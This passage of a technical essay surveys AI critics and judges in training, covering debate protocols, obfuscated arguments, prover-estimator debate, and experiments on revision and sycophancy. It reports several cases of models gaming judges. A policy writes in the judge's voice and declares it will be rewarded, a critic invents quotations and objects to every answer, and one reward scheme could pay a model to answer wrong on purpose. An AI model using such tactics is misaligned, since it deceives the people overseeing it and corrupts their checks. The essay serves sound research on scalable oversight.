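Trębacz and colleagues recommend the opposite priorities for judges used in training, putting catching as many mistakes as possible ahead of avoiding false alarms. But a judge that always objects to the same correct construction will teach the policy to avoid it. They warn of a version of this danger, that a policy trained too hard to please such a judge may become overly cautious, and they treat the deployed reviewer as a separate training task.

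According to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, the company's reviewer uses several agents to look for bugs in parallel, then verifies their findings in a separate step to filter out false alarms. The share of Anthropic's code changes that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%, and engineers marked less than 1% of the findings as incorrect. The reviews are expensive because they are thorough, averaging $15 to $25 each.

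It is hard to tell from such figures how precise these reviewers are. At OpenAI, programmers changed their code after 52.7% of the Codex reviewer's comments. This figure excludes correct comments that programmers ignored and includes false ones that they believed. Anthropic's figure can overstate precision, because an engineer may ignore a false finding without marking it. OpenHands, which develops coding agents, defines precision in *The Verification Stack* (2026) as the share of its reviewer's suggestions that programmers incorporate, as counted by a language model. That share would rise even if a programmer followed the comment "Don't include n" and broke a correct function.

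The Codex reviewer and the agent that writes the code are also the same underlying model, so the agent might learn to write bugs that the reviewer does not notice. Trębacz and colleagues cannot measure this directly, so they compared how often programmers changed code in response to the reviewer's comments. Programmers made a change after 46% of comments on code written entirely by Codex and 53% of comments on code written by people. They consider the reviewer similarly effective on both. Neither percentage includes bugs the reviewer did not comment on.

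## Critics rewarded for convincing a judge

Critiques from CTRL, CriticGPT and the proof critic could be checked against tests, planted bugs or mathematicians' scores, but many tasks offer no such check. A developer can still train a critic for these tasks by rewarding it when it persuades a judge to reject an answer. The policy answers, the critic attacks the answer, and the judge reads both and decides between them. If the policy's reward is *r*, the critic's is 1 − *r*. When six of the judge's eight votes go to the policy, the policy gets 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25.

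This is a form of debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed as a training method in *AI safety via debate*. *RLAC* also set the two rewards against each other, but a validator checked the critic's claim. In debate, the judge's opinion is the only check, so the method can work only if true complaints are usually more convincing than false ones.

### Why a real fault should be easier to show

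Irving and colleagues base debate on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. They treat whether this holds in a particular setting as an empirical question, but they also give a theoretical reason to hope that it does. A small version of one of their examples illustrates that reason.

Suppose the policy claims there are 26 primes below 100, when there are 25. It has to split its count, and gives 15 below 50 and 11 from 50 to 99. The first figure is right, so the critic challenges the second, and the policy has to split that range too. After a few more rounds the dispute comes down to one number, perhaps 91, which the policy counted as prime. The judge only has to check that the parts add up and, at the end, whether 91 is prime (it isn't, since 91 = 7 × 13). Each round halves the range, so a dispute about the first billion numbers would take only about 30 rounds.

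The formal result concerns a judge that can do only a modest amount of computation. Alone, this judge can check solutions to problems in the class NP, where a correct answer comes with a short proof. With two perfect debaters, it can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. Irving and colleagues call this an analogy because no trained model plays perfectly.

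Irving and colleagues ran only one experiment, a simple one with images. Two programs argued over which digit a picture showed by revealing pixels to a classifier. With six pixels, the classifier's accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9%. The programs could choose misleading pixels but could not fake them. The researchers warn that debate works only if what debaters reveal cannot be a lie, and a language model that quotes an answer can easily misquote it.

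### Faults that the critic cannot locate

The prime-counting critic wins because it can tell which half of the count is wrong. In *Debate update*, a 2020 report on debates between people, Barnes and Christiano found that dishonest debaters could often avoid this kind of defeat by building long arguments with a fatal error that neither side could locate. Barnes and Christiano call these obfuscated arguments.

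Barnes and Christiano's simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes. A standard test quickly shows that the number is not prime, without revealing its factors. A dishonest policy can still argue that it has no prime factor below some value X and none above X. At least one of these claims must be false, but the critic can't identify which without some information about the factors, which are extremely hard to find. Barnes and Christiano doubt that this argument would succeed, because the critic could explain to the judge why factoring a number is so much harder than testing whether it is prime. They found no comparable rebuttal to the arguments their debaters made about physics problems.

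The method for building these arguments is fairly general. The dishonest debater picks a plausible subclaim that would support its answer and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. It then defends that subclaim in the same way and repeats the process. After enough steps, it is either defending something true or has several false claims that it can treat as established.

Checking steps at random doesn't help much. If one of an argument's thousand steps is wrong, ten random checks find it only 1% of the time. Otherwise, the judge sees ten correct steps, as it would in a sound argument. The critic can honestly say that there is probably a mistake somewhere, but that is true of any long argument. If the critic can win only by making a specific complaint, it has a reason to invent one.

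Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, redesigned the game so that a critic can win by honestly expressing doubt. The policy becomes a prover, which splits its answer into subclaims. The critic becomes an estimator, which only states how likely each subclaim is to be true. The prover chooses a subclaim, says whether the estimate is too high or too low, and then splits that subclaim further. A human judges the last subclaim. In each round, if the prover named the right direction, it gains in proportion to the estimator's error.

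Suppose one of the prover's ten subclaims is false and neither side can tell which. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. The prover will probably choose a true one, for which the estimate is off by only 0.1. If it hides another fault in the same way at the next level, the error shrinks to about 0.01. The prover therefore gets very little reward for an argument whose flaw it cannot find.

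Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator in this game can hold down a dishonest prover's average reward using only a limited multiple of the prover's computation, even if the argument is obfuscated. That multiple grows about eightfold with each extra subclaim per step, so the guarantee is useful only when each step has very few subclaims.

An honest prover can also win if it can answer every subclaim correctly and its argument is stable. An argument is stable if small doubts about its parts cause only a small doubt about its conclusion. More exactly, if each subclaim's answer has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion may change with a probability of at most ρε, where a lower ρ means a more stable argument.

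If two-thirds of the studies of a drug found it effective, a critic would have to discredit a quarter of those favourable studies to overturn the claim that most did, which gives a ρ of 4. A chain of ten steps that must all hold has a ρ of 10, because ten separate 1% risks can add up to 10%. With *d* levels of subclaims, the honest prover's guaranteed reward is 1/ρ^(*d*+1). For three levels, that is 1/256 when ρ is 4 and 1/10,000 when ρ is 10. Differences that small could easily be lost in the noise of a real judge's verdicts.

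If a correct answer has no stable argument, the game rejects it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this the safe choice, since the protocol cannot distinguish an unstable argument from a false one. But the game could then reject many correct answers. Barnes and Christiano had already said that many important decisions probably lack arguments small or robust enough to verify through debate. The first version of the theorem defined stability in a way that broke the proof, and the current version corrects this.

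Nobody has yet shown the protocol working with trained language models. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried it on questions about long passages, and their models settled into strategies that exploited the estimator or conveyed nothing useful. They attribute this to a mismatch between what the game rewards and what models can learn through training. But the result is weak evidence about what a capable model would do, because they started from a one-billion-parameter model that sometimes failed to state a valid probability before training.

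### Training with and without a critic

The simpler game, with a policy, a critic and a judge, has produced better evidence. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) was the first work to show that training debaters can make a judge more accurate. But its debaters argued for assigned answers to reading-comprehension questions, so it could not test whether training on the game improves a policy's answers.

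*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested that at Google DeepMind on competition mathematics problems. The policy was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed frozen. The judge could solve about two-thirds of the problems itself. The policy started slightly below that level and soon passed it, so for most of the training a weaker model was judging a stronger one.

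One model played both policy and critic, with different instructions for each role, and learned from both. It could reason privately before writing, but the judge and the opposing side saw only the final text. The judge voted eight times on whether the policy's final answer was correct, and the share of votes in favour became the policy's reward. Kenton and colleagues used the answer key only for measurement, except in one comparison run where it supplied the reward.

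They measured the judge's accuracy with the Matthews correlation coefficient:

MCC = (*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) / √((*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*))

*TP* is the number of right answers that the judge accepts, *TN* the wrong answers it rejects, *FP* the wrong answers it accepts, and *FN* the right answers it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0. A useless judge can still have high accuracy. If 75 of 100 answers are right, a judge that accepts 74 of the right answers and 24 of the wrong ones has an accuracy of 75%, and so does a judge that accepts 63 of the right ones and 13 of the wrong ones. The first judge's coefficient is 0.08 and the second's is 0.32. Kenton and colleagues count a falling coefficient as reward hacking.

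Without a critic, the coefficient fell steadily. The policy's reward kept rising while its accuracy rose, peaked and then declined. With a critic, the coefficient held up for much longer, and accuracy levelled off near its peak. The peak accuracies on problems held back from training were:

- 72.6% with the judge alone
- 74.7% with the judge and a critic
- 77.3% with the answer key

The critic therefore recovered about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the answer key. The improvement is only two percentage points, and Kenton and colleagues think it matters less than the stability afterwards. They are probably right, because a developer without an answer key cannot see the peak and stop training there.

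Both results call for some caution. The figures pool three runs without a critic and four with one, and the answer-key figure comes from a single run. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.9% probability that debate reached the higher peak, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at one problem as independent. For debate, they also cut the learning rate to a quarter and used half of each batch to train the critic, so slower training could explain some of the delay in hacking.

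The policy's answers are more direct evidence that the critic changed what the policy learned. Without a critic, the policy began to write passages in the voice of the judge or of an imaginary critic. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its answers contained such passages, and by 60% almost all did. In one problem, a secretary types letters from the top of a pile, and the task is to count the typing orders still possible after lunch. The policy answered 128. It then wrote that the critic could find no flaws and that the judge would follow the argument easily, and ended by writing repeatedly that it was going to be rewarded. The correct number is 704, because the last letter can arrive at several points in the afternoon or may already have been typed before lunch. The judge repeated the policy's reasoning and accepted it.

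During training, the judge's visible explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The habits that fooled the judge also seemed to transfer to new problems more easily than mathematical skill did. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge's weaknesses are much the same across questions, while the mathematics needed differs with each problem.

With a critic, the policy did not develop the impersonation habit, although it still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed. The judge kept checking the mathematics step by step. In one exchange, the policy calculated a minimum at a value that the variables could not reach. The critic explained this in fewer than 100 words, and the judge rejected the answer.

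Two other changes did not protect the judge. Showing it two solutions and asking for the better one led to faster hacking than having it judge them one at a time, and making the policy write in short numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy.

### How the critics exploited the judge

The critic also learned to win, and much of what it learned had little to do with finding errors. In most runs, it had instructions to be impartial, put the truth first and confirm correct solutions. It often confirmed them early in training, but by late training it rarely conceded that a solution was correct, and it behaved just like a critic instructed to make the strongest case against every answer.

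The reward explains this well enough. If all eight votes would go to a correct answer, a critic that confirms it earns 0. A critic that quibbles about whether the problem meant real or complex numbers earns 0.125 if it changes one vote. The critic therefore loses no reward by objecting, whatever its instructions are.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a post with the same title as the paper, accept this as part of the design. They compare the critic to a highly motivated defence attorney, who argues one side regardless of the truth. After training, a developer keeps only the policy's first answer, so a lying critic does no direct harm to users as long as the policy learns to give better answers. They were still disappointed by the critic's tactics, which included bold type, capital letters and demands that the judge recognise a catastrophic flaw.

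In preliminary runs without a limit on the critic's visible text, the critiques grew much longer, and the critic won on almost every prompt by exploiting the judge's preference for length. According to Brown-Cohen and Kenton, the policy's accuracy collapsed in these runs. A policy can't learn much if it always loses. The critic also has an advantage because it writes after seeing the answer and can adapt its attack, while the policy must prepare for every possible attack.

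Kenton and colleagues therefore limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalized the critic for going over. This kept the game balanced, although at 150 words the critic was more aggressive and occasionally dominated. Such a tight limit also prevents the critic from properly explaining a subtle error. "Don't include n" fits easily into 50 words, but an explanation of a gap in a long proof may not, and a weak judge often most needs help with the errors that take longest to explain. Kenton and colleagues think that without a restriction like this, debate will by default produce critics that hack the judge.

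They then weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than fifty words. The critic began to bluff, inventing quotations from the policy's answer and falsely claiming that the policy had misread the question. These bluffs easily swayed the judge. A program could have caught many of them by comparing each quotation with the answer, which would have restored some of the protection that real pixels gave in the image experiment.

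Letting the policy reply also helped when the judge was weakened. The judge was more accurate, and the policy did almost as well as it had with the normal judge and no reply. The replies were not good examples of honest argument, since the policy also began using bold type, capitals and accusations. The extra round brought no advantage with the normal judge.

In a further test, Kenton and colleagues told the policy to give wrong answers and the critic to lead the weakened judge to the wrong verdict. The policy soon began solving problems correctly despite its instruction, because that was the easier way to win. The critic kept inventing errors throughout, and the judge's verdicts got worse, yet the policy's peak accuracy was about the same as in ordinary debate.

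A policy can improve under a dishonest critic because, under GRPO, a bias that affects every answer equally does no harm. If false critiques cut the acceptance rate of right answers from 90% to 50% and that of wrong answers from 50% to 10%, right answers keep their 40-point lead. False critiques do harm when they reduce that lead, either by working better against right answers than wrong ones or by pushing every answer's reward to zero. Even when the policy improves, the critiques are of little use for revising an answer or helping a person check one, because the critic has learned to object to everything.

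### A critic paid for the truth

An alternative is to reward the critic for moving the judge towards the correct verdict. This requires an answer key, but it can show whether the critic lacks the ability to find errors or only the incentive to report them honestly. Kenton and colleagues compared two rewards for the critic, keeping the policy fixed. The critic learned reasonably well when rewarded for saying whether an answer was correct, but improved only slowly when rewarded for getting a frozen judge to reach the correct verdict.

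The critic could therefore learn to recognise errors, but much of the difficulty was getting the judge to accept them. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge may stick too closely to its first impression, or that its votes may be too noisy to learn from, but they didn't investigate which. Either would limit how much an honest critic can achieve. A dishonest critic doesn't face quite the same problem, because it can choose whatever complaint the judge is most likely to believe.

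It is also unclear how much training the critic needs, which matters because a critic that needed none would avoid most of the gaming. In Kenton and colleagues' preliminary tests, debate with a frozen critic did no better than the judge alone, and they concluded that policy and critic must learn together. They also cite a 2026 experiment that imitated training by choosing the best of many sampled debates. Adding a critic improved accuracy there too, but optimising the critic contributed little. The two results may not conflict, because choosing among samples can only find tactics that a model already uses sometimes.

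### The same game with a different result

In another concurrent experiment that Kenton and colleagues discuss, the policy's accuracy rose while the critic increasingly exploited the judge. The policy and critic were Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct, and the weaker of the two judges was Llama 3.1 8B. The critic learned to declare every solution incomplete and inadequate in strong, emotive language. In a four-turn version, it first agreed that the solution seemed correct, then attacked it in the last turn, when the policy could no longer reply. The judge rejected more and more correct answers.

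Kenton and colleagues attribute the contrast mainly to the difficulty of the task. The other experiment used an easier set of mathematics problems, on which the starting policy already did very well, and limited the policy's reasoning to 768 tokens (several hundred words). In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, the policy still had a lot to learn about both solving problems and criticising solutions. When most answers are already right, a critic has few real faults to find, so it can raise its reward mainly by making false complaints.

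The length of the critiques may matter just as much. A critique of 768 tokens is several times longer than the 150 words that Kenton and colleagues allowed, and their critic overwhelmed the judge when its critiques had no length limit. Having the last word cannot explain the difference by itself, because the critic also spoke last in their main experiment. The two experiments differ in too many ways to tell which cause mattered most, and the published curves from the concurrent one come from a single random seed. In both experiments, the critic learned to exploit the judge, but the policy still improved.

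### When a critique helps the judge

Before training starts, a developer can check whether critiques improve the judge's verdicts. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested this without training, using five pairs of models. A stronger model answered a problem and argued for its answer. In debate, a critic then said whether it agreed with the answer and why, while in the comparison condition the judge saw only the stronger model's argument. The table shows how much the critic changed the judge's accuracy, measured by macro-F1.

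| Task | Policy and critic | Judge | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 |
| Logic puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Logic puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |
| Programming | GPT-OSS-120B | GPT-OSS-20B | +1.4 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 |

The last two changes could be due to chance. The first change depends on the wording of the instructions, and a simpler prompt reduced it to 7.3 points. In the three pairs that benefited, the critic lowered the rate at which the judge accepted wrong answers by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, without making the judge reject many more right ones. This is useful for training because policies exploit false acceptances.

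Elasky and colleagues identify two conditions for a benefit. The critic must be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge must treat the critique as a claim to check. In the two pairs without a benefit, critic and judge were about equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judges also checked far less after reading a critique, and summarised the critic's disagreement instead of testing it. For example, if a critic says that a program fails on an empty list, a judge that checks the claim will trace what the program does with one, rather than just note that the critic has raised concerns about empty lists.

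Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, and the two conditions always held or failed together, so the experiment can't show whether either would be enough alone. Elasky and colleagues also acknowledge that both conditions may partly reflect the models' general ability. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), a post they rewrote after adding mathematics problems, describes the same split in terms of a minimum level of judge ability. Letting the two sides answer each other made no difference in the original experiment, so a single critique brought nearly all the benefit with less computation.

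Their critic was also free to agree with the answer and gained nothing by winning, so a judge can learn something from such a critic's opinion alone. After training with a reward of 1 − *r*, the critic objects to almost everything, so an objection alone is almost no evidence about whether the answer is right. The judge has to rely entirely on checking the particular complaint. A critic and judge that meet both conditions before training may therefore fail them later, and a developer would need to repeat the test during training.

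Some researchers would rather have the models cooperate than compete. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had two models look for the exact point on which they disagreed and allowed either to change its answer. Judges reached the correct answer 62.1% of the time, compared with 49.2% after a debate in which neither side could give way. The experiment used existing models without further training or rewards for the judge's decision, and Jiang and colleagues assume that the models generally reason honestly. Training on the judge's verdict could undermine that assumption, as it did for the critic that was supposed to put the truth first.

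## How mistaken critiques spoil revised answers and training data

Kenton and colleagues' critic attacked correct answers because its reward favoured objecting. An honest critic can do similar damage by mistake. If it writes "Don't include n" when the user did want n, a policy that revises the function deletes the correct `+ 1` and then trains on the incorrect function. A judge that reads the critique while comparing two functions may reject the correct one, which teaches the reward model the wrong preference. In self-distillation, the policy learns to answer as though it had read the false critique.

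### When revision does more harm than good

Suppose a policy writes 1,000 answers, of which 100 are flawed, and a critic finds fault with 80% of the flawed answers and 15% of the sound ones. Because sound answers outnumber flawed ones nine to one, the critic produces 80 true critiques and 135 false ones, a precision of 80/215, or 37%. (This counts every critique of a flawed answer as true, although some will name the wrong flaw.) If revision fixes half of the 80 flawed answers and breaks 30% of the 135 sound ones, it repairs 40 answers and breaks about 40, so accuracy stays about the same.

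More generally, let *p* be the share of flawed answers, *R* the critic's recall, and *F* the share of sound answers it criticises. Let *f* be the share of criticised flawed answers that revision fixes, and *b* the share of criticised sound answers that it breaks. Revision changes the share of sound answers by

*pRf* − (1 − *p*)*Fb*,

so it helps only if

*p* / (1 − *p*) > *Fb* / (*Rf*).

In the example, *Fb* is 0.045 and *Rf* is 0.4, so revision helps only if more than about 10.1% of answers are flawed. Equivalently, the critic's precision must exceed *b* / (*b* + *f*), which is 37.5%.

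The same critic therefore becomes less useful as the policy improves. With 200 flawed answers in 1,000, it would repair 80 and break 36 sound ones, but with 50 flawed answers, it would repair 20 and break about 43. Training a critic with the correction reward that Xi and colleagues tested also increases the number of sound answers at risk.

How much an answer key helps depends on where the developer applies it. Discarding every incorrect revision removes the 40 broken answers and the 40 flawed ones that revision failed to fix. That leaves about 135 correct revisions, of which 40 are repaired answers and about 95 are sound answers that survived a false critique. These answers are safe to imitate, but about 70% of the critiques attached to them are false, which is still a problem if the developer trains a critic on those critiques or uses them in self-distillation. Keeping only revisions that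 turned a wrong answer into a right one removes the false critiques too, but leaves just 40 examples.

The developer can also check the answer against the key before the critic writes anything. *Double-Checker* (2025), a method for training models to critique and revise their own reasoning, uses different prompts to generate critiques of correct and incorrect answers. This should prevent most false verdicts, although a critic that knows an answer is wrong can still misstate why. In *Learning from Supervision with Semantic and Episodic Memory* (2025), critics sometimes stuck to a misunderstanding even after seeing the correct answer. The researchers then required each critique to begin by restating that answer, and found the critiques noticeably better.

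### How readily models give up correct answers

The 30% break rate in the example was an assumption. Measured rates range from zero to over 90%, depending on the model, the task and the wording of the criticism.

In *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026), researchers told GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-5.2 that an earlier answer was incorrect, without giving a reason. Each model abandoned about 30% of its correct answers. Adding a critique written without the correct answer lowered this to 10.2% for GPT-4 Turbo, but only to 27.1% for GPT-5.2. When the researchers gave a critique without saying the answer was wrong, neither model abandoned any correct answers. Each figure comes from only about 49 tests, but being told the answer was wrong seems to be the main reason the models abandoned correct answers. However, GPT-4 Turbo also rarely changed its wrong answers unless it was told they were wrong.

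The time a model has to reconsider also matters. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, asked four small open models multiple-choice questions and replied to every answer, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The models could write a short or a long reply before answering again. The table shows some of the results on two question sets, MMLU and ARC-Challenge.

| Model and questions | Reply limit (tokens) | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Change in accuracy (points) |
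|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 96 | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 1,024 | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 96 | 13.0% | 21.8% | −2.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 1,024 | 12.6% | 43.1% | +3.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC | 96 | 3.6% | 21.3% | −0.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC | 1,024 | 3.6% | 49.6% | +3.9 |
| OLMo-2 7B, ARC | 1,024 | 12.8% | 36.8% | −1.2 |

Longer replies helped mainly by letting the models correct more wrong answers, and did little to stop them abandoning right ones. Lee's rule for when a challenge helps is

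*a* < *c* / (*c* + *k*),

where *a* is the accuracy before the challenge, *c* the share of wrong answers corrected and *k* the share of right answers abandoned. This is the break-even condition above for a critic that objects to everything. For OLMo-2 on ARC, the threshold is 74.2% and the model's initial accuracy was 76.6%, so the rule predicts a small loss. The measured loss of 1.2 points could be due to chance.

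This suggests that training on revisions should let the policy reason at length before it rewrites an answer, since a policy that must revise in a few words fails to use many true critiques. Lee tested only models of up to 8 billion parameters and a single challenge that gave no reason, and a false critique with a plausible reason may be harder to resist.

In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to a false critique. The user suggested a particular wrong answer and asked whether the model was sure. Averaged over four sets of questions, the models abandoned between 17.1% (Qwen3-8B) and 73.6% (Llama-3.2-3B) of their right answers. On EX-FEVER, a fact-checking set, three of the four models abandoned more than 90%. The assumed break rate of 30% is therefore not pessimistic, at least for small models.

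### Training a policy to accept only good criticism

Larger models also give up correct answers. In *ReCrit*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) challenged the answers that Qwen3-max, one of Alibaba's largest models, gave to a set of biomedical questions. Criticism turned wrong answers into right ones on 4.65% of the questions and right answers into wrong ones on 6.98%. The model lost about one in seven of the answers it had originally gotten right.

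A reward for the final answer alone treats a policy that fixed a mistake the same as one that was right all along. Xu and colleagues instead base the reward on the change:

| First answer | Answer after criticism | Their name for it | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Correction | +1.0 |
| Right | Right | Robustness | +0.6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Boundary | −0.1 |
| Right | Wrong | Sycophancy | −1.0 |

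The reward for keeping a right answer is 1.6 higher than for abandoning it, but the reward for fixing a wrong answer is only 1.1 higher than for leaving it wrong. On a question with two possible answers, a policy that maximises this reward should switch only if it estimates that its first answer has less than a 41% chance of being right. The threshold would be 50% under a reward for the final answer. The small penalty for staying wrong encourages the policy to keep looking for mistakes. In Xu and colleagues' tests, a larger penalty made it change more right answers.

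Another problem with the reward is that it gives 1.0 for a wrong first answer followed by a correction but only 0.6 for two right answers, so a policy trained on both answers could gain by getting the first one wrong on purpose. Xu and colleagues apply the training mainly to the second answer, which should remove most of this incentive. Their results show no clear sign that the models learned to get first answers wrong on purpose. Accuracy on first answers fell slightly on all three test sets for a 4-billion-parameter model, but rose or stayed level for a 9-billion-parameter model.

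After training, average accuracy following criticism rose from 38.15% to 51.49% for the smaller model and from 45.40% to 55.59% for the larger one. Most of this gain came from using criticism better, and little came from resisting it. The larger model corrected wrong answers on 13.54% of all questions, up from 2.78%, but it also abandoned right answers more often, on 4.58% of questions, up from 2.68%.

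The increase in abandoned answers came from a separately trained model that read the policy's answers and reasoned briefly before choosing the final one. Without that step, the policy corrected 8.11% and abandoned only 1.68%, for an accuracy of 53.00%. Rewarding only the final answer barely improved accuracy, because corrections (3.89%) and abandoned answers (3.72%) nearly cancelled out.

The critiques in this training were set phrases that opposed, questioned or supported the answer without making a specific claim about it. The policy learned to recheck its work under pressure, but that does not show whether it would also learn to reject a specific false claim such as "Don't include n".

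Training a model to keep its answers under pressure can also make it ignore good evidence. Ma and colleagues trained models to keep right answers when challenged, then tested whether they would still correct wrong answers when shown a true reference note. On EX-FEVER, the training lowered the share of right answers Llama-3.1-8B abandoned by 32.9 percentage points, but it also lowered the share of wrong answers the model corrected by 53.7 points, or by 48.9 points when the user presented the note's contents as a personal opinion. Across models and datasets, the training reduced yielding to pressure in 12 of 16 cases, and in 9 of those 12 the model also became worse at using evidence.

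In that example, training on both skills together made Llama-3.1-8B abandon right answers 26.4 points less often and use evidence slightly better. But in 7 of the 16 cases, joint training still failed to improve both skills.

Ma and colleagues found that many of the same neurons and attention heads drive both the correction of wrong answers and the abandonment of right ones, which may explain the trade-off. Lee found a similar link in Qwen3-4B: adjusting the model's internal activations until it abandoned no right answers also cut its corrections from 13.8% to 1.5%. That test didn't let the model reason. In Lee's other tests, the two behaviours shared an internal signal when replies were cut short, but not when the models could finish reasoning. Giving models more room to reason might therefore ease the trade-off.

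### When a sound answer loses a comparison

False critiques can also corrupt preference data. Suppose a developer draws random pairs from the same 1,000 answers, and the judge prefers whichever answer the critic did not criticise. In 1,000 such pairs, about 810 contain two sound answers, 180 contain one sound and one flawed answer, and 10 contain two flawed ones. If the critic's errors are independent, it criticises exactly one answer in about 338 pairs. The judge's preference is based on a true critique in about 126 of these pairs and on a false one in about 212.

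A flawed answer beats a sound one in only about five of those 212 pairs. Nearly all the others contain two sound answers and should be ties. Such labels are harmless if the critic's complaints have nothing in common, but if the complaints often concern `range`, the reward model will learn to give lower scores to functions that use it. A person who compares answers with a critic's help can make the same mistake.

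A critique can also mislead a reward model even when the labels are right. Ye, Greenlee-Scott and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques*, trained reward models on human preferences, with a model-written critique attached to each answer. When the reward model started from a base model, critiques from GPT-4 Turbo raised its accuracy on reasoning questions from 71.8% to 85.3%. When it started from Command R, which had already had further training, accuracy fell from 90.3% without critiques to 87.1% with GPT-4 Turbo's critiques and 74.5% with those from a weak 7-billion-parameter model. The test answers also came with critiques, so these losses combine harm from training with mistakes caused by misleading critiques during the test.

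Yu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models*, filter critiques before training on them. Their model writes several scored critiques of each answer, and they keep only those whose scores agree with the human preference. They then summarise or rank the remaining critiques. The resulting reward models were 3.7% to 7.3% more accurate than standard reward models and prompted judges.

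This filter removes many critiques that would push the reward model towards the wrong answer. But it mainly checks the verdict, so a critique that reaches the right verdict for a false reason can pass. It also discards a true critique if the human label is wrong.

### Learning from a critique without checking it

In self-distillation, the same model acts as teacher and student, and only the teacher sees the feedback. Hübotter and colleagues call their method SDPO. It minimises the difference between the two sets of predictions at every word of the original answer:

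loss = Σₜ KL( π(· | *x*, *y*₍<ₜ₎) ‖ π(· | *x*, *f*, *y*₍<ₜ₎) )

Here *x* is the prompt, *f* the feedback, *y*₍<ₜ₎ the answer up to word *t*, and KL a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Training changes only the student's side, so the teacher cannot reduce the loss by ignoring the feedback. In effect, each possible next word gets its own advantage:

log( probability with the feedback / probability without it ).

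Suppose the policy gives the `+` in `n + 1` a probability of 0.9, and the critique "Don't include n" lowers this to 0.1. The advantage is log(0.1/0.9), or about −2.2, whether or not n belonged there. The objective has no separate term for whether the answer was correct. It relies on the model predicting better after reading the feedback, which may not happen when the critic is mistaken.

Hübotter and colleagues acknowledge that SDPO may fail if the feedback is misleading. They also tested a mixture that weights the GRPO advantage by λ and SDPO's by 1 − λ. Suppose the correct function has a GRPO advantage of +0.5 and λ is 0.9. The `+` then gets 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 2.2 = +0.23, so the reward outweighs the false critique. If every answer in the group is correct, the GRPO advantage is 0, and the false critique still pushes the policy in the wrong direction. In their experiments, the mixture helped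 a weak 0.6-billion-parameter model but slightly hurt stronger ones.

Song and colleagues built a truth check into one of their two methods, RLTF-SD. The policy writes a first answer, reads a critique and writes a revised answer *y*₁. Training then changes the probability of giving *y*₁ in response to the original prompt, in proportion to

*A* = reward of *y*₁ − average reward of the first answers.

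If a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0, and six of eight first answers were right, the average reward is 0.75. A revision that a false critique has made wrong gets 0 − 0.75 = −0.75, so training makes it less likely. A correct revision gets +0.25. A false critique can therefore leave the policy unharmed if the reward is accurate. In creative writing, where a model judges the answers, a judge that makes the same mistake as the critic would reward the spoiled revision.

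Song and colleagues subtract the average reward of the first answers because the usual GRPO average, taken over the revisions themselves, would give every revision an advantage of 0 if the critiques were so good that all the revisions succeeded. The policy would then learn nothing from them.

Their other method, RLTF-FM, trains the policy to predict the critique itself by adding the loss

−log π(*critique* | *prompt*, *answer*)

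to ordinary training. This term rewards the policy for reproducing the critic's words, true or false. The trained policy can then write critiques of its own answers and revise them, so a mistake learned from the critic could return whenever the policy checks its work. With a much larger model as the critic, the method did well. An 8-billion-parameter policy solved 88.0% of a set of logic puzzles, compared with 80.2% for RLTF-SD and 37.3% for GRPO. These results show what imitating a strong critic can achieve, and they leave open what happens with a poor one.

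Both papers also largely avoid false-positive critiques. Song and colleagues normally end the exchange when the first answer is correct, so the critic doesn't comment on it. SDPO's standard template uses a successful attempt as an example of a correct solution and leaves out the feedback on it. The main results therefore concern feedback on wrong answers. A developer who trained on users' complaints often could not apply the same safeguard.

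Later work supports caution about extending SDPO beyond tasks with automatic checks. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a critical review of self-distillation, describes it as suited to areas such as code and tool use, where software can provide the feedback. Even there, accurate feedback doesn't always help. In *Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026), a 120-billion-parameter model trained to write code for graphics processors reached 26.3% when its teacher was given execution feedback and 30.4% when the teacher was given only the prompt. Feedback lowered the result on all three random seeds. The researchers suggest that a model this large may already have the information in the error messages.

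### What weak critics can teach strong policies

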